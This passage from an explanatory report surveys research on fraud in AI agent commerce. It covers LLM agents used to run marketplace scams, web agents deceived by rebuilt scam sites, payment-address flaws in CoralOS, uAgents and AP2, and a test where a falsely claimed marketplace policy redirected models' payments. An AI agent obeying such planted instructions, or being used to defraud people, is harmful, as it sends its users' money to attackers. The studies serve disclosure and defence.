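The 61% is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and to pay a fee once satisfied. Running both sides cost at most 1.5 cents per conversation, so at $35 per victim, a fraudster would cover that cost if one person in about 2,300 paid. This leaves out the expense of opening accounts and replacing those that a marketplace closes.

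Scam websites can also deceive agents. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported scam websites and sent web-browsing agents to them with ordinary tasks. The sites deceived the agents between 11% and 35% of the time, depending on which of six models the agent used. The agents were more likely to make a payment than to hand over passwords or wallet details.

Both studies are controlled tests. They show that people could use agents for fraud and that agents can fall for it, but not how often either happens.

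### Weaknesses with no known victims

Some agent software sends money without checking who will receive it. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) reports 33 weaknesses in the systems CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and AP2. For example, when CoralOS hires an agent on another server, it uses the payment address that server provides without confirming that the address belongs to the intended seller, so a dishonest server could supply someone else's.

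This would happen whatever language model the buyer used, because no model makes the decision. A better buyer agent therefore doesn't help, though it does help against the exaggerated descriptions in *Magentic Marketplace*.

Louck demonstrated about a third of the weaknesses on running software and inferred the rest from code. The payment test stopped before any transfer, so no real money moved. The AP2 findings concern published sample code, which companies may change before using it, but three of them, including a failure to enforce limits on who may receive a payment, come from the AP2 specification itself.

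In another test, Louck gave eight models a service description that falsely claimed marketplace policy required payment to a different address. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large complied at least 99% of the time, and GPT-4o complied 68% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Most of these models were old by late 2026, but size and age alone don't explain the difference, since Claude 3 Haiku is a small, old model.

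Louck reported the findings to all three developers on 6 July 2026. Google's reward programme for security reports declined the AP2 findings, and the other two developers had not responded when the paper appeared three weeks later. Louck also built a filter that stopped all six tested attempts to misuse a payment address or identity, but it needs a trustworthy register that links addresses to their owners.

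Flaws in payment software can also make an honest seller look dishonest. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes weaknesses that can leave a seller unpaid or cause a buyer to pay and receive nothing. A buyer who receives nothing might give the seller a bad review for a fault in the payment process.

### Whether false claims have reduced real trade

None of these studies measures whether misrepresentation has reduced trade between agents, and the x402 records show why counting payments isn't enough to find out. Payments on Base fell from 64 million in November 2025 to about 12 million in January 2026, and the number of paying accounts fell from 175,000 in October to under 15,000 in January. These drops could have causes other than a collapse in trust. October's activity followed the launch of a token that people could obtain by making payments, much of November's came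 from accounts paying themselves, and the main facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January. A loss of trust in the same months could have gone undetected in these counts.

Each source also lacks data needed to measure trust. Payment records don't show the quality of what was bought, reviews rarely identify a purchase, and a mismatch between a tool's code and its description doesn't show whether any buyer relied on the description. The ledger studies also miss purchases that agents make by card. The World Economic Forum article says Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports travel and retail purchases, and cites Visa data on agent-initiated payments moving from pilots into real use. These purchases involve real goods, but the seller may be an ordinary shop rather than another agent, and the card companies hold the records of what went wrong.

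Fraud and attacks on payments are probably overrepresented among the cases that become public. A stolen payment leaves a trace and a victim with a reason to complain, whereas bad work can go unnoticed. Security researchers also look for weaknesses and publish the ones they find, while companies have little reason to publicise their own agents' false claims.

Studies of stores for agent "skills" (packaged instructions and code that an agent can install) have similar limits. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills, and warns that its rates may soon change. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026 but excluded the most popular skills and unused ones. A rate from either sample could differ greatly from a typical buyer's risk.

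ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but at most 0.6% of reviews on any of the three blockchains include it. If reviewers routinely attached that proof and evaluators published their verdicts on the work, researchers could track individual buyers before and after a bad purchase to see whether they stopped buying, switched sellers or kept buying from the same seller.
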